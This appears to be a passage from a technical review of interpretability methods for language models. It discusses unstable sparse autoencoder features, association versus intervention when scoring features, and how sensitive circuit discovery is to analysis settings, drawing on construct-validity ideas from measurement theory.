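These are also perpendicular and of length one. The best match for each of the original features has a similarity of 2/3, or 0.67, so at a cut-off of 0.7 the two SAEs share no features when the unit is a direction. They overlap completely when the unit is a subspace, because both sets span the same three-dimensional subspace, and any vector that is a combination of one set's features is also a combination of the other's.

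Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many features are unstable, meaning they don't recur across training runs, because each run divides the same low-dimensional space differently. They simulated data with 80 known features that pointed in unrestricted directions and 20 that lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane differently. In GPT-2, the unstable features of one run occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of that space closely approximated the space occupied by unstable features in other runs.

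That space is still large. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable features filled 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768. A random subspace of 480 dimensions would contain 480/768, or 62%, of a typical vector's squared length. Overlap between subspaces this large should therefore be compared with a high chance level, whereas the chance level for matching single directions is practically zero. Gerasimov and colleagues also say their evidence supports a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that every unstable feature comes from it.

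A researcher who uses subspaces may be able to report that a region of the activations recurs across runs even when a particular feature does not. But a subspace has no single activation value to track or single direction to add when steering the model, and it often can't be described in one line. The researcher also has to choose its dimension, because a subspace that is too small misses part of the structure and one that is too large overlaps with almost anything.

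### Association and intervention

A feature that recurs in every run may still have no influence on the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. Researchers often look for influential features by running the model on many prompts and choosing the features whose activity is most strongly associated with the behaviour. They measure this association with a correlation, a comparison of averages or a probe (a simple model that predicts the behaviour from the feature's activity). They then intervene on the chosen features by adding their directions to the activations (steering) or by ablating them.

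When a sparse autoencoder has thousands of features, some will correlate with any given behaviour by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this by comparing each feature with an artificial copy that has similar statistics but no link to the behaviour. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, the method kept 129 of 512 features for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The test shows only that these features are associated with the label, although Enkhbayar describes them as genuine. The 512 candidates were the most active of 32,768 features, so the finding that a quarter were relevant doesn't extend to the rest.

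Even a perfect association doesn't determine what an intervention will do. Suppose two features, A and B, always have the same activity on ordinary prompts, and the model's output always equals that activity. Several rules for computing the output fit these observations equally well:

| Rule inside the model | Change predicted by a probe on A | Actual effect of raising A alone by 1 |
|---|---|---|
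| Output = A | +1 | +1 |
| Output = B | +1 | 0 |
| Output = 2B − A | +1 | −1 |

More prompts of the same kind would not help, because A and B never separate in them. The intervention separates A and B, creating a state that the prompts didn't produce. Guo, Li and Chen prove a general version of this result in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026). If an intervention moves the activations in a direction that the prompts don't cover, then without further assumptions about the model, observed activity doesn't determine the size or sign of the intervention's effect. In their tests, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions that the prompts covered, partly because each group had at most eleven prompts.

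Researchers with access to the model's weights can use the gradient instead. It gives the rate at which the output would change if each activation changed slightly. If Δ is the change that an intervention makes to the activations and ∇F is the gradient of the output, the predicted effect is

α = average over prompts of Δ · ∇F

This takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. The prediction is exact only for very small changes, because the gradient can vary over larger ones.

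Guo and colleagues show that the gap between a probe's prediction and α has three sources. The output may depend nonlinearly on the activations, so the slope of a line fitted across prompts differs from the slope at a given prompt. The probe may pick up the influence of other activations that are correlated with the feature, as in the example of A and B. The size of an ablation may also vary with the model's sensitivity, because ablating a feature makes the largest change on the prompts where the feature is most active.

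In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An association method called FDFI, which allows for dependence between features, selected and ranked 39 features for this kind of question. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the second ablation changed the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both effects closely.

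Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required the gradient method to do better. The example therefore illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is. The effect was smaller on the other prompts they show. Ablating the 23rd feature raised the probability of "Arabic" for Lebanon from 0.448 to 0.462, and of "Italian" for Italy from 0.622 to 0.629.

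The broader evidence comes from four language models and eleven tasks, including factual recall, antonyms and arithmetic. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, and the probe 17% to 35%, which is worse than chance. The probe did so badly mainly because it used only the last token of the prompt. If a feature was not active there, the probe predicted no change, which counted as a miss. Probes that averaged over all the tokens almost never had this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases. The gap between the gradient and the last-token probe therefore reflects both the general weakness of association and the choice of token position.

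The size of an intervention matters too. Guo and colleagues tested whether each score could identify the feature with the strongest steering effect in 28 combinations of model and task. Choosing at random would succeed in about three of them.

| Steering strength | Gradient | FDFI | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (one standard deviation) | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| The feature's maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
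| Five times the maximum | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The gradient is a much better guide for small and moderate changes, but at five times the maximum activation it is only slightly better than chance. Anyone planning to steer that strongly would need to test the features at that strength.

Finally, Guo and colleagues selected sets of up to ten features and ablated them on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation or by probe in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23 combinations, but their average effect was smaller in Gemma-2-2B, and the overall advantage over FDFI was not statistically clear. The test measures how much the answer's probability changes, which is also what the gradient method selects for. Like the masking tests on sets of attention heads, it shows which components can change the output but not what they represent.

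## Circuits across thousands of analysis settings

Researchers usually use an algorithm to select the components and connections that make up a circuit. The algorithm's settings affect the circuit's size, which connections it contains and where in the model the behaviour seems to take place.

### How circuit discovery works

Researchers first describe the model as a graph. In GPT-2 small, the nodes are the input, 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks and the output. Every component can read what earlier components wrote to the residual stream, and each of these links is an edge. A head has separate edges for its queries, keys and values, which brings the total to 32,491 edges.

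They then choose a task. A much-studied one is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Anna gave a book to". The right answer is "Tom". Each prompt x has a corrupted partner x′, for example the same sentence with three different names, which doesn't point to either answer. To score an edge e, researchers run the model on x but give that edge the value it has on x′:

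S(e) = Y(x, with e set to its value on x′) − Y(x)

Y measures the output. On IOI, Y is often the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Tom" minus its raw score for "Anna". If Y drops sharply, the edge was carrying information that the answer depends on.

Testing every edge on every prompt is slow, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores at once by multiplying the change in each edge's value by the gradient of Y. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between x and x′. Researchers average the scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges. Another algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use no interventions. They predict each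 component's recorded activity from that of earlier components and keep only the strongest links.

### An earlier warning about faithfulness

Researchers call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate everything else. On IOI, a common measure is

faithfulness = logit difference with only the circuit intact / logit difference of the full model

Wang and colleagues mapped an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by hand and reported a faithfulness of 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* remeasured the same circuit with other reasonable settings. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score. Taking replacement values from single corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered it, and so did ablating at every token position instead of only the positions the circuit left out. Some combinations of settings gave scores above 100%,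 and others gave scores below zero.

Even the order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The second method also gave higher scores on the real circuit. Scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even when the circuit does not match the model on many prompts.

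The settings can also change which circuit is correct. The same paper examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only each character's position. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted inputs, so the edge looks unnecessary under resample ablation, which preserves this information, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Three discovery algorithms had appeared to make mistakes on this model because they used resample ablation while the reference circuit assumed zero ablation. Against a reference circuit based on resample ablation, all three were perfect.

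### 15,840 ways to find one circuit

In an August 2026 study, Mahale varied seven choices together on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run.

| Choice | What it settles | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery objective | What the algorithm scores edges against | 7 |
| Ablation | What replaces an edge's normal value | 7 |
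| Corrupted input | Which altered prompts supply the replacement | 4 |
| Metric | How to judge the resulting circuit | 4 |
| Size threshold | How well the circuit must do on the metric | 3 |
| Prompt variant | Which form of the prompts to use | 2 |
| Seed | Which prompts to sample | 5 |

Two of the ablation methods ignore the corrupted input, and the other five can each use any of the four kinds. That makes 22 combinations, and 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications. Every run with one of the discovery objectives crashed because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840 specifications.

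No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of the 15,840 specifications (52%). A circuit did meet it in 3,947 of the 3,960 specifications that used comprehensiveness, a metric based on how much damage removing the circuit does, but in only 22% to 37% of those that used each of the other three metrics. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the 7,561 remaining specifications, compared with 25% in the original design. This imbalance affects all the percentages below.

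A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short written claim. Mahale did not use a language model for this step, because its wording might have varied for reasons unrelated to the circuits. The main version of the claim has two parts, the layers where most of the circuit lies and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed in size. This allows nine possible claims, and all nine occurred:

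| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

Two figures summarise how much the claims agree. The flip rate F is the probability that two different specifications, chosen at random, give different claims. If n_c of the N specifications give claim c, then

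F = 1 − (sum over claims of n_c(n_c − 1)) / (N(N − 1))

The modal share is the proportion of specifications that give the most common claim:

π* = (largest n_c) / N

If five of ten specifications point to early layers, four to late layers and one to middle layers, the flip rate is 1 − (20 + 12 + 0) / 90, or 64%, and the modal share is 50%.

In Mahale's data the flip rate was 73.2% and the modal share 41.1%. With nine claims, the flip rate can't go much above 89%, so 73% is close to the worst possible result. The two most common claims also contradict each other, with one placing the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers.

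Less detailed claims agree more often, but they still flip often. When the claim mentioned only the layers, the flip rate was 57.3%. Mahale also wrote claims for a person affected by an automated decision, based on which part of the input matters. The simplest version had only two possible statements and still flipped in 39.5% of pairs. Moving the boundaries between "sparse", "moderate" and "distributed" changed the main flip rate only slightly, to between 70% and 77%.

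### The effect of circuit size

One remedy would be for everyone to agree on a setting. Mahale calculated the flip rate among specifications that shared the same option for one choice but could differ in the others:

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted input | 70.9% |
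| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The metric matters most, but more than half of all pairs still disagree when it is fixed. Ablation and corruption seem to matter little here, but fixing one choice at a time can miss an effect that depends on two choices together. The combination of ablation and corruption accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale).

Circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, has a larger effect than any of the seven choices. The threshold determines size, so it isn't a setting in the grid. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5%, or 27.1% for claims about layers only.

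That average combines two very different groups. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim. Among smaller circuits, pairs of equal size led to different claims 34% to 58% of the time, depending on the size, and about 45% of the time overall.

The largest circuits also account for much of the split between early and late layers. Their shared claim must be "early layers, distributed", because no other claim is common enough to include them all. Without them, late layers lead by 68% to 19%. The label may not be informative for circuits this large. Random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touch all 156 heads and MLP blocks, and the program gives them all the same claim. If the largest discovered circuits also touch nearly everything, "early layers" reflects how the program handles such circuits more than where GPT-2 small tracks names.

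Combining circuit sizes can make comparisons between discovered and random circuits misleading. Across all sizes, random circuits had a lower flip rate than discovered ones (67.7% compared with 73.2%) because large random circuits never disagree. With size fixed, discovered circuits were more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3% for random ones. This advantage comes entirely from circuits of 10 to 200 edges, while from 500 to 2,000 edges the random circuits still agreed more often. Discovery therefore finds something other than noise, at least in small circuits.

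Circuit size also distorts the overlap figures. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges, and the mean overlap was 14%, about 45 times what chance would give for two circuits of 200 edges. But based on the number of circuits of each size, about 47% of all pairs differ in size by a factor of 25 or more, so they could not overlap by more than 4% even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one. The median is therefore weak evidence of whether circuits of similar size contain the same edges.

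The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had planned a smaller version on Pythia-160M, another small language model, but had not run it by August 2026. The grid is also limited to methods in the software library, so it leaves out some that researchers could defend.

### A rule for filing explanations

Mahale turned circuits into written claims because of the EU AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation covering "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. Mahale considers a provider that uses a circuit to meet these duties. The document would be of little use if a second competent analyst, using the same tools on the same system, would have filed a contradictory one.

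The proposed rule is that a claim is fit to file at tolerance α if

π* ≥ 1 − α

At a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the specifications must give the same claim. The provider would list every defensible setting with a citation for each, publish the program that turns circuits into claims, and report the modal share, the flip rate and how many specifications it discarded. A regulator would not have to decide which setting is correct. None of Mahale's six versions of the claim passed, even at 20%. The version with only two possible statements came closest, with a modal share of 72.9%.

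The rule is simple to apply, but passing it would prove little by itself. In Mahale's data, a provider who considered only circuits of 5,000 edges or more would get a modal share of 100%, even though the claim might come mainly from the program. Vaguer statements would also raise the modal share, up to 100% if every circuit led to the same sentence. The list of settings and the wording of the claims would therefore need as much scrutiny as the final percentage.

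### Many circuits, one mechanism

Different circuits can represent the same mechanism. If a model has several routes that do the same job, an algorithm searching for a small circuit may keep one route on one run and another on the next. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is common, and that researchers should not treat different edges as evidence of different computation.

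They used a copying task in which the model sees five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to supply the target. The task was the same in all five conditions, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. Running ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

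Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Overlap within a band was only slightly higher, at 0.79 and 0.39, so most of the variation appeared even when the kind of input stayed the same. The circuits mostly worked on each other's inputs. In the four larger models, they averaged 88% to 96% accuracy on the inputs they were found on and 86% to 95% on the others. The main exception was in the largest model, where circuits found on common words scored 72% on rarer words, compared with about 83% for circuits found on those rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others.

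A second test started from the core of edges that all five conditions shared. This core alone did much worse than a full circuit. Adding edges from one condition's circuit improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as it did on that condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues say the added edges were found in only one condition. However, the gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added edges probably included some that several conditions shared, which would make the high transfer less surprising. Keeping only edges found in at least three of the five conditions provides clearer support, because it recovered 99% or more of the gap in the four larger models.

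The tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or using a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablations in six of these models confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, and accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 58% when a circuit for one rule was tested on the other.

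Applied to Mahale's results, the objection is that contradictory claims might describe interchangeable circuits. Mahale's reply is that the circuits don't get the same prompts right. Any two of them agreed on 60% of prompts on average, counting a prompt as agreement if both were right or both were wrong. Some agreement is inevitable, since two unrelated circuits that are each right 70% of the time will agree on 58% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

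κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

This shows that the circuits make different errors, but not whether they use different mechanisms. Kappa can be close to zero for two circuits that both work well. If each is wrong on 5 of 100 prompts, and they are never wrong on the same prompt, they agree on 90 prompts and kappa is −0.05. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found low values, although they consider their circuits interchangeable. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but kappa was 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different conditions and near zero for circuits from the same condition.

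Mahale's smallest circuits have the opposite problem, in that they barely perform the task. Accuracy ranged from 95% for large circuits down to 51% for small ones, little better than choosing between the two names at random. A third of the specifications produced circuits of only 10 edges. Such circuits will make unrelated errors, whatever mechanism the full model uses. The discovery method may be partly responsible, since Mahale used methods from the EAP family. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG and ACDC circuits with the same number of edges. In the four larger models, the EAP-IG circuits scored between 2% and 15%, while the ACDC circuits scored between 88% and 96%.

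The two studies also changed different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input words and kept the ablation method, metric and threshold the same. Mahale changed all of these, and the compiled transformer shows that changing the ablation can change what a circuit has to do. Circuits may well be interchangeable across inputs but not across methods. Testing this would require running the transfer experiment on circuits that come from different methods and all perform the task well.

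The way researchers run a circuit can also hide differences between circuits. Some researchers keep only the selected edges, while others keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. In the largest Pythia model, the second method raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points. An incomplete circuit can therefore look almost perfect because edges outside it account for much of the measured accuracy.

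### Whether a unique circuit exists

The disagreement would be easier to resolve if every behaviour had exactly one correct circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is true in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate. They use the statistical term "identifiable" to mean that only one explanation satisfies the criteria.

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps, so in principle researchers can look inside the network to see which one it uses.

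Examining the network's internals produced multiple explanations of its behaviour. Many different subsets of the network reproduced that behaviour with no errors, and the neurons in one such circuit often had several valid interpretations as logical steps. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Each algorithm fitted perfectly in more than one place.

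These explanations are incompatible because they make different claims about the same behaviour at the same level of detail. The result shows that more than one explanation can pass the usual tests, even without sampling error or approximation. The networks were tiny, so it does not show how many rival circuits a language model has. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any explanation that lets someone reliably predict or control a model may be enough if that is their only aim, but finding out how the model actually reaches its answer would require stricter criteria.

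### Variation between prompts

The choice of prompts is a separate source of instability. A circuit is usually meant to describe a whole task, but researchers estimate its edge scores from a limited sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) therefore treat an edge's score as varying from prompt to prompt. The goal is to estimate its average over all possible prompts for the task.

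Averaging an edge's scores across prompts can hide its importance. If an edge scores +2 on half the prompts and −1.8 on the other half, its average is only 0.1, and an algorithm might drop it although it matters on every prompt. The cut-off for keeping edges also adds instability, because a small shift in two nearly equal averages can change which edge is kept.

The researchers calculated exact scores, without the EAP approximation, for every edge in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts. The scores still varied widely between prompts, so faster approximations are not the only cause of instability, though they made it worse. When they varied several settings together on another task, predicting a later year than the one in the prompt, the researchers again found many different circuits. They recommend repeating the whole discovery process on resampled prompts and reporting how much the circuits differ.

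In Mahale's results, fixing the sampling seed while the other six choices varied lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points. This shows that agreeing on a sample of prompts would not make analysts agree on the result. It does not show that one analyst, with the other choices fixed, would get the same circuit from a new sample.

### Stable circuits that are not specific

A circuit can be consistent because it contains parts that the model needs for nearly everything. This likely explains why Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but not specific to a task, while neuron circuits are specific but not consistent. The table shows how much more accuracy a task lost, on average, from removing its own circuit than from removing another task's.

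| Unit | Extra loss from own circuit, EAP-IG | Extra loss from own circuit, relevance method |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of them with a strong attention sink. These components would appear in almost any circuit for this model, so finding them in a new circuit is weak evidence about how the model does that task.

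Li and Subramani separated the components shared by each pair of circuits from those found in only one. For most tasks, removing the components found only in that task's circuit damaged performance on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself. Addition was the exception, where removing these components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

In Gemma-2-2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tried SAE features, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits but only slightly more consistent from one example to the next. SAE features in this model therefore didn't combine the specificity of neurons with the stability of large components.

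## What agreement between definitions shows

Reasonable definitions of the same component often give different results. It is tempting to conclude that a finding that changes in this way is unreliable. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A claim about a component should not depend on arbitrary measuring choices.
2. The definitions being compared differ only in arbitrary choices.
3. The result changes between them.
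4. Therefore, the evidence does not establish the claim.

The conclusion follows if the other three statements are true, but each of them can be false. It is hardest to judge whether the choices are arbitrary.

### When a change of definition matters

A claim can depend on a measurement choice as long as it includes that choice. For example, 99.0% of heads in LLaMA3-8B give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average in 64-token texts, and choosing a different cut-off can't make this false. The claim "Nearly every head in LLaMA3-8B has a sink" omits the procedure, so it should hold under other reasonable definitions of a sink.

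Some constructs also have no sharp boundary, so the number of components that qualify depends on the cut-off. For example, lowering the cut-off for retrieval scores raises the number of retrieval heads but leaves their ranking unchanged. This is a reason to doubt any particular count, but not to doubt that some heads copy from the needle.

Repeating a measurement rarely gives exactly the same answer, so a difference can be attributed to a new definition only if it is larger than the variation between repeats. This was true of the visual heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, where reading attention from different tokens changed the list of heads far more than using a new sample of images did. Results can also differ without conflicting, as when structurally different circuits carry out the same function. Other results do seem to conflict, and *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes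 two studies that gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model but proposed incompatible mechanisms.

When two definitions conflict, one may simply be better. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, but that doesn't make temperature a doubtful concept. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use the thermometer to show how a measure can become a better standard than the one that first justified it. Thermometer readings roughly matched how hot things felt, but observers agreed on them more closely, they made physical laws more regular, and a theory eventually explained why thermometers worked.

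### One concept or many

The definitions may measure different things. The physicist Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations, such as the steps for measuring a length. Measuring a length with a rod and measuring it by timing light are different operations, so strictly speaking they give two concepts of length. Getting the same number wherever both methods can be used is a practical reason to keep one name, but it doesn't prove that they measure a single quantity.

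On Bridgman's view, copying heads and query-focused heads are different concepts, so the small overlap between their top-ranked heads is a discovery about how the two are related, not a sign that either finding is fragile. His view also implies that researchers should not apply a conclusion from one procedure to another just because both use the name "retrieval head".

But taken literally, the view means that no definition can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports Donald Gillies's objection that if a procedure defines its own concept, asking whether the procedure is valid is pointless. Carl Hempel objected that concepts would multiply endlessly and prevent a unified theory. *Operationism again* recounts L. J. Russell's 1928 objection that if a ruler and triangulation measure different concepts of length, so do two different rulers. Mahale's 15,840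 specifications would likewise give 15,840 concepts of a circuit, and no two results could contradict each other.

Cronbach and Meehl hold instead that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things researchers can observe. Two different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct. Physicists can therefore speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, although they measure the two in entirely different ways. For retrieval heads, the network might include the predictions that the heads attend to the relevant passage, that their output makes the passage's words more likely, and that masking them harms answers that depend on the passage more than it harms answers from memory.

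People who define a term differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, so evidence that a test measures aggressiveness in one sense can be evidence against it in the other. Similarly, a better measurement would not settle whether a head that adds the same long vector on every text is inactive, because it is inactive if "inactive" means carrying no information about the input, but not if it means adding nothing.

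In *The Measurement Revolution*, a review of measurement in economics, Dell and Rambachan (2026) separate defining a construct from observing it. They point out that a researcher with many definitions that are easy to apply is choosing between constructs, not just between ways of measuring one. In circuit discovery, estimating an edge's score with a gradient instead of computing it exactly changes only the observation, while switching from zero to mean ablation changes what it means for the edge to matter.

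### Convergent and discriminant validity

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes two kinds of evidence that researchers need to show that different procedures measure the same construct. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same construct agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs do not agree too closely.

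Campbell and Fiske illustrate the need for both with a 1937 study of animals' drives. Hunger measured with an obstruction box correlated at 0.48 with hunger measured with an activity wheel, which looks like reasonable agreement. But when the wheel measured both hunger and thirst, the two correlated at 0.87. That was about as high as the correlation between repeated wheel measurements of the same drive (0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst), so the wheel hardly distinguished the two drives.

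The same could happen with attention heads. Suppose a researcher scores every head for retrieval and for induction, once by its attention and once by the damage from ablating it. These are invented correlations:

| Scores compared | Same construct | Same method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval by attention, retrieval by ablation | Yes | No | 0.40 |
| Induction by attention, induction by ablation | Yes | No | 0.45 |
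| Retrieval by attention, induction by attention | No | Yes | 0.70 |
| Retrieval by ablation, induction by ablation | No | Yes | 0.65 |
| Retrieval by attention, induction by ablation | No | No | 0.38 |
| Induction by attention, retrieval by ablation | No | No | 0.42 |

The correlation of 0.40 in the first row seems to support the retrieval label only when read alone. It is no higher than the correlations in the last two rows, where the scores share neither construct nor method. It is also well below 0.70, so a head's attention score for retrieval predicts its attention score for induction better than it predicts how removing the head affects retrieval.

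For a retrieval label to have convergent validity, it would have to agree with a method that doesn't read attention weights, such as replacing the head's output and measuring the change in the answer. Discriminant validity would require the score to track retrieval better than it tracks induction, general importance or attention to the first token. Many labels would have difficulty passing the discriminant test. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and blocks hurt performance on that task little more than removing another task's circuit did, and methods for editing "knowledge neurons" could also change grammar.

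Cronbach and Meehl note that when two scores disagree, either score may be wrong, or the idea of the construct may be. Discriminant failures, in which scores for different functions correlate, are also ambiguous, because one head may really perform both functions. Each comparison narrows the possibilities, but no single correlation can validate a label.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares this approach with Denny Borsboom's causal account, which holds that a measure is valid only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for broad capabilities such as reasoning, partly because interpretability research has mainly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours. Borsboom's account may suit the narrower roles of model components better,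 because researchers can build small models in which they know what each part does and check whether a score identifies the right parts. The transformer compiled from a known program allowed such a check, but even there the correct circuit depended on the ablation method.

### Agreement from a shared source

Agreement can also mislead. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, discusses the long scientific tradition of using several methods to establish that a phenomenon exists and what it is like. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen quote a definition based on that essay, in which something is robust if it remains the same under many "(at least partially) independent derivations". The derivations need this independence because methods that share an error will agree on it.

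A calculation shows how much. Suppose four scores each have a correlation of 0.6 with the construct, and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Then

correlation between any two scores = 0.36 + 0.64ρ

correlation of their average with the construct = 2.4 / √(4 + 12(0.36 + 0.64ρ))

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Correlation between any two scores | Correlation of the average with the construct |
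|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The top row is an example from *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021). Averaging four mediocre scores gives a fairly good one if their errors are independent, but if the scores agree perfectly, the average is no better than any one of them. In this example, more agreement means less information because all the extra agreement comes from shared error.

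Scores computed from the same attention weights are likely to share errors. If a position can attend to 64 tokens and gives the first one 0.9 of its attention, the entropy of its attention cannot exceed 0.74 nats, compared with a maximum of 4.16 for 64 tokens. Once we know the first-token weight is high, low entropy therefore adds little evidence that the head is inactive. Both scores would wrongly suggest that the head is inactive if the first token's value vector were large. Ablation is a more independent check because it measures how the model's answer changes without the head, although it can go wrong in other ways, such as by damaging the model in general.

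Two methods can also agree because a third factor affects both. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that when researchers look for a common ability behind many benchmark scores, they often recover a proxy for model size. Depth could similarly affect scores for attention heads. Two scores that both rise towards the later layers will be correlated across the whole model even if unrelated within each layer. Bayram guarded against a similar problem by shuffling the retrieval labels only within layers.

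Philosophers disagree about what kind of independence is needed. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) explains that Bayesian accounts typically rely on probabilistic independence. Harris also examines the limits of Jonah Schupbach's alternative, which treats robustness analysis as explanatory reasoning. On the explanatory approach, a new method is useful if it can rule out another explanation for the existing agreement. Suppose two attention scores both indicate that a head retrieves information, but the head might attend to the passage without affecting the answer. A third attention score would not rule this out, but replacing the head's output could.

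### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain choices

Del Giudice and Gangestad provide a way to judge whether measuring choices are arbitrary. They call options equivalent if there is good reason to expect them to measure the same effect with similar validity and precision. Options are non-equivalent if one is known to be less valid or less precise, or if they measure different effects. If a researcher can't tell, the choice is uncertain. Some choices in interpretability research might be classified like this:

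| Choice | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or 800 histogram bins for a neuron's activations | Equivalent | Both approximate the same distribution |
| Zeroing a slice before or after the output matrix | Non-equivalent | After the matrix, the slice does not belong to one head |
| Zero or mean ablation | Non-equivalent | They remove different things |
| Attention from the last token or the question's tokens | Uncertain | The model might use the image at either point |

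Only equivalent options belong together in one multiverse analysis. Researchers should explore uncertain options separately, because disagreement between their results may be informative. For the visual heads, this disagreement was a clue to where in the prompt the model takes in information from the image.

The reasons for calling options equivalent must not depend on the result. If researchers counted options as equivalent only when they gave the same answer, no finding could be shown to be fragile. Del Giudice and Gangestad also require researchers to justify each decision in detail, which makes it harder to keep only the options that support a preferred conclusion.

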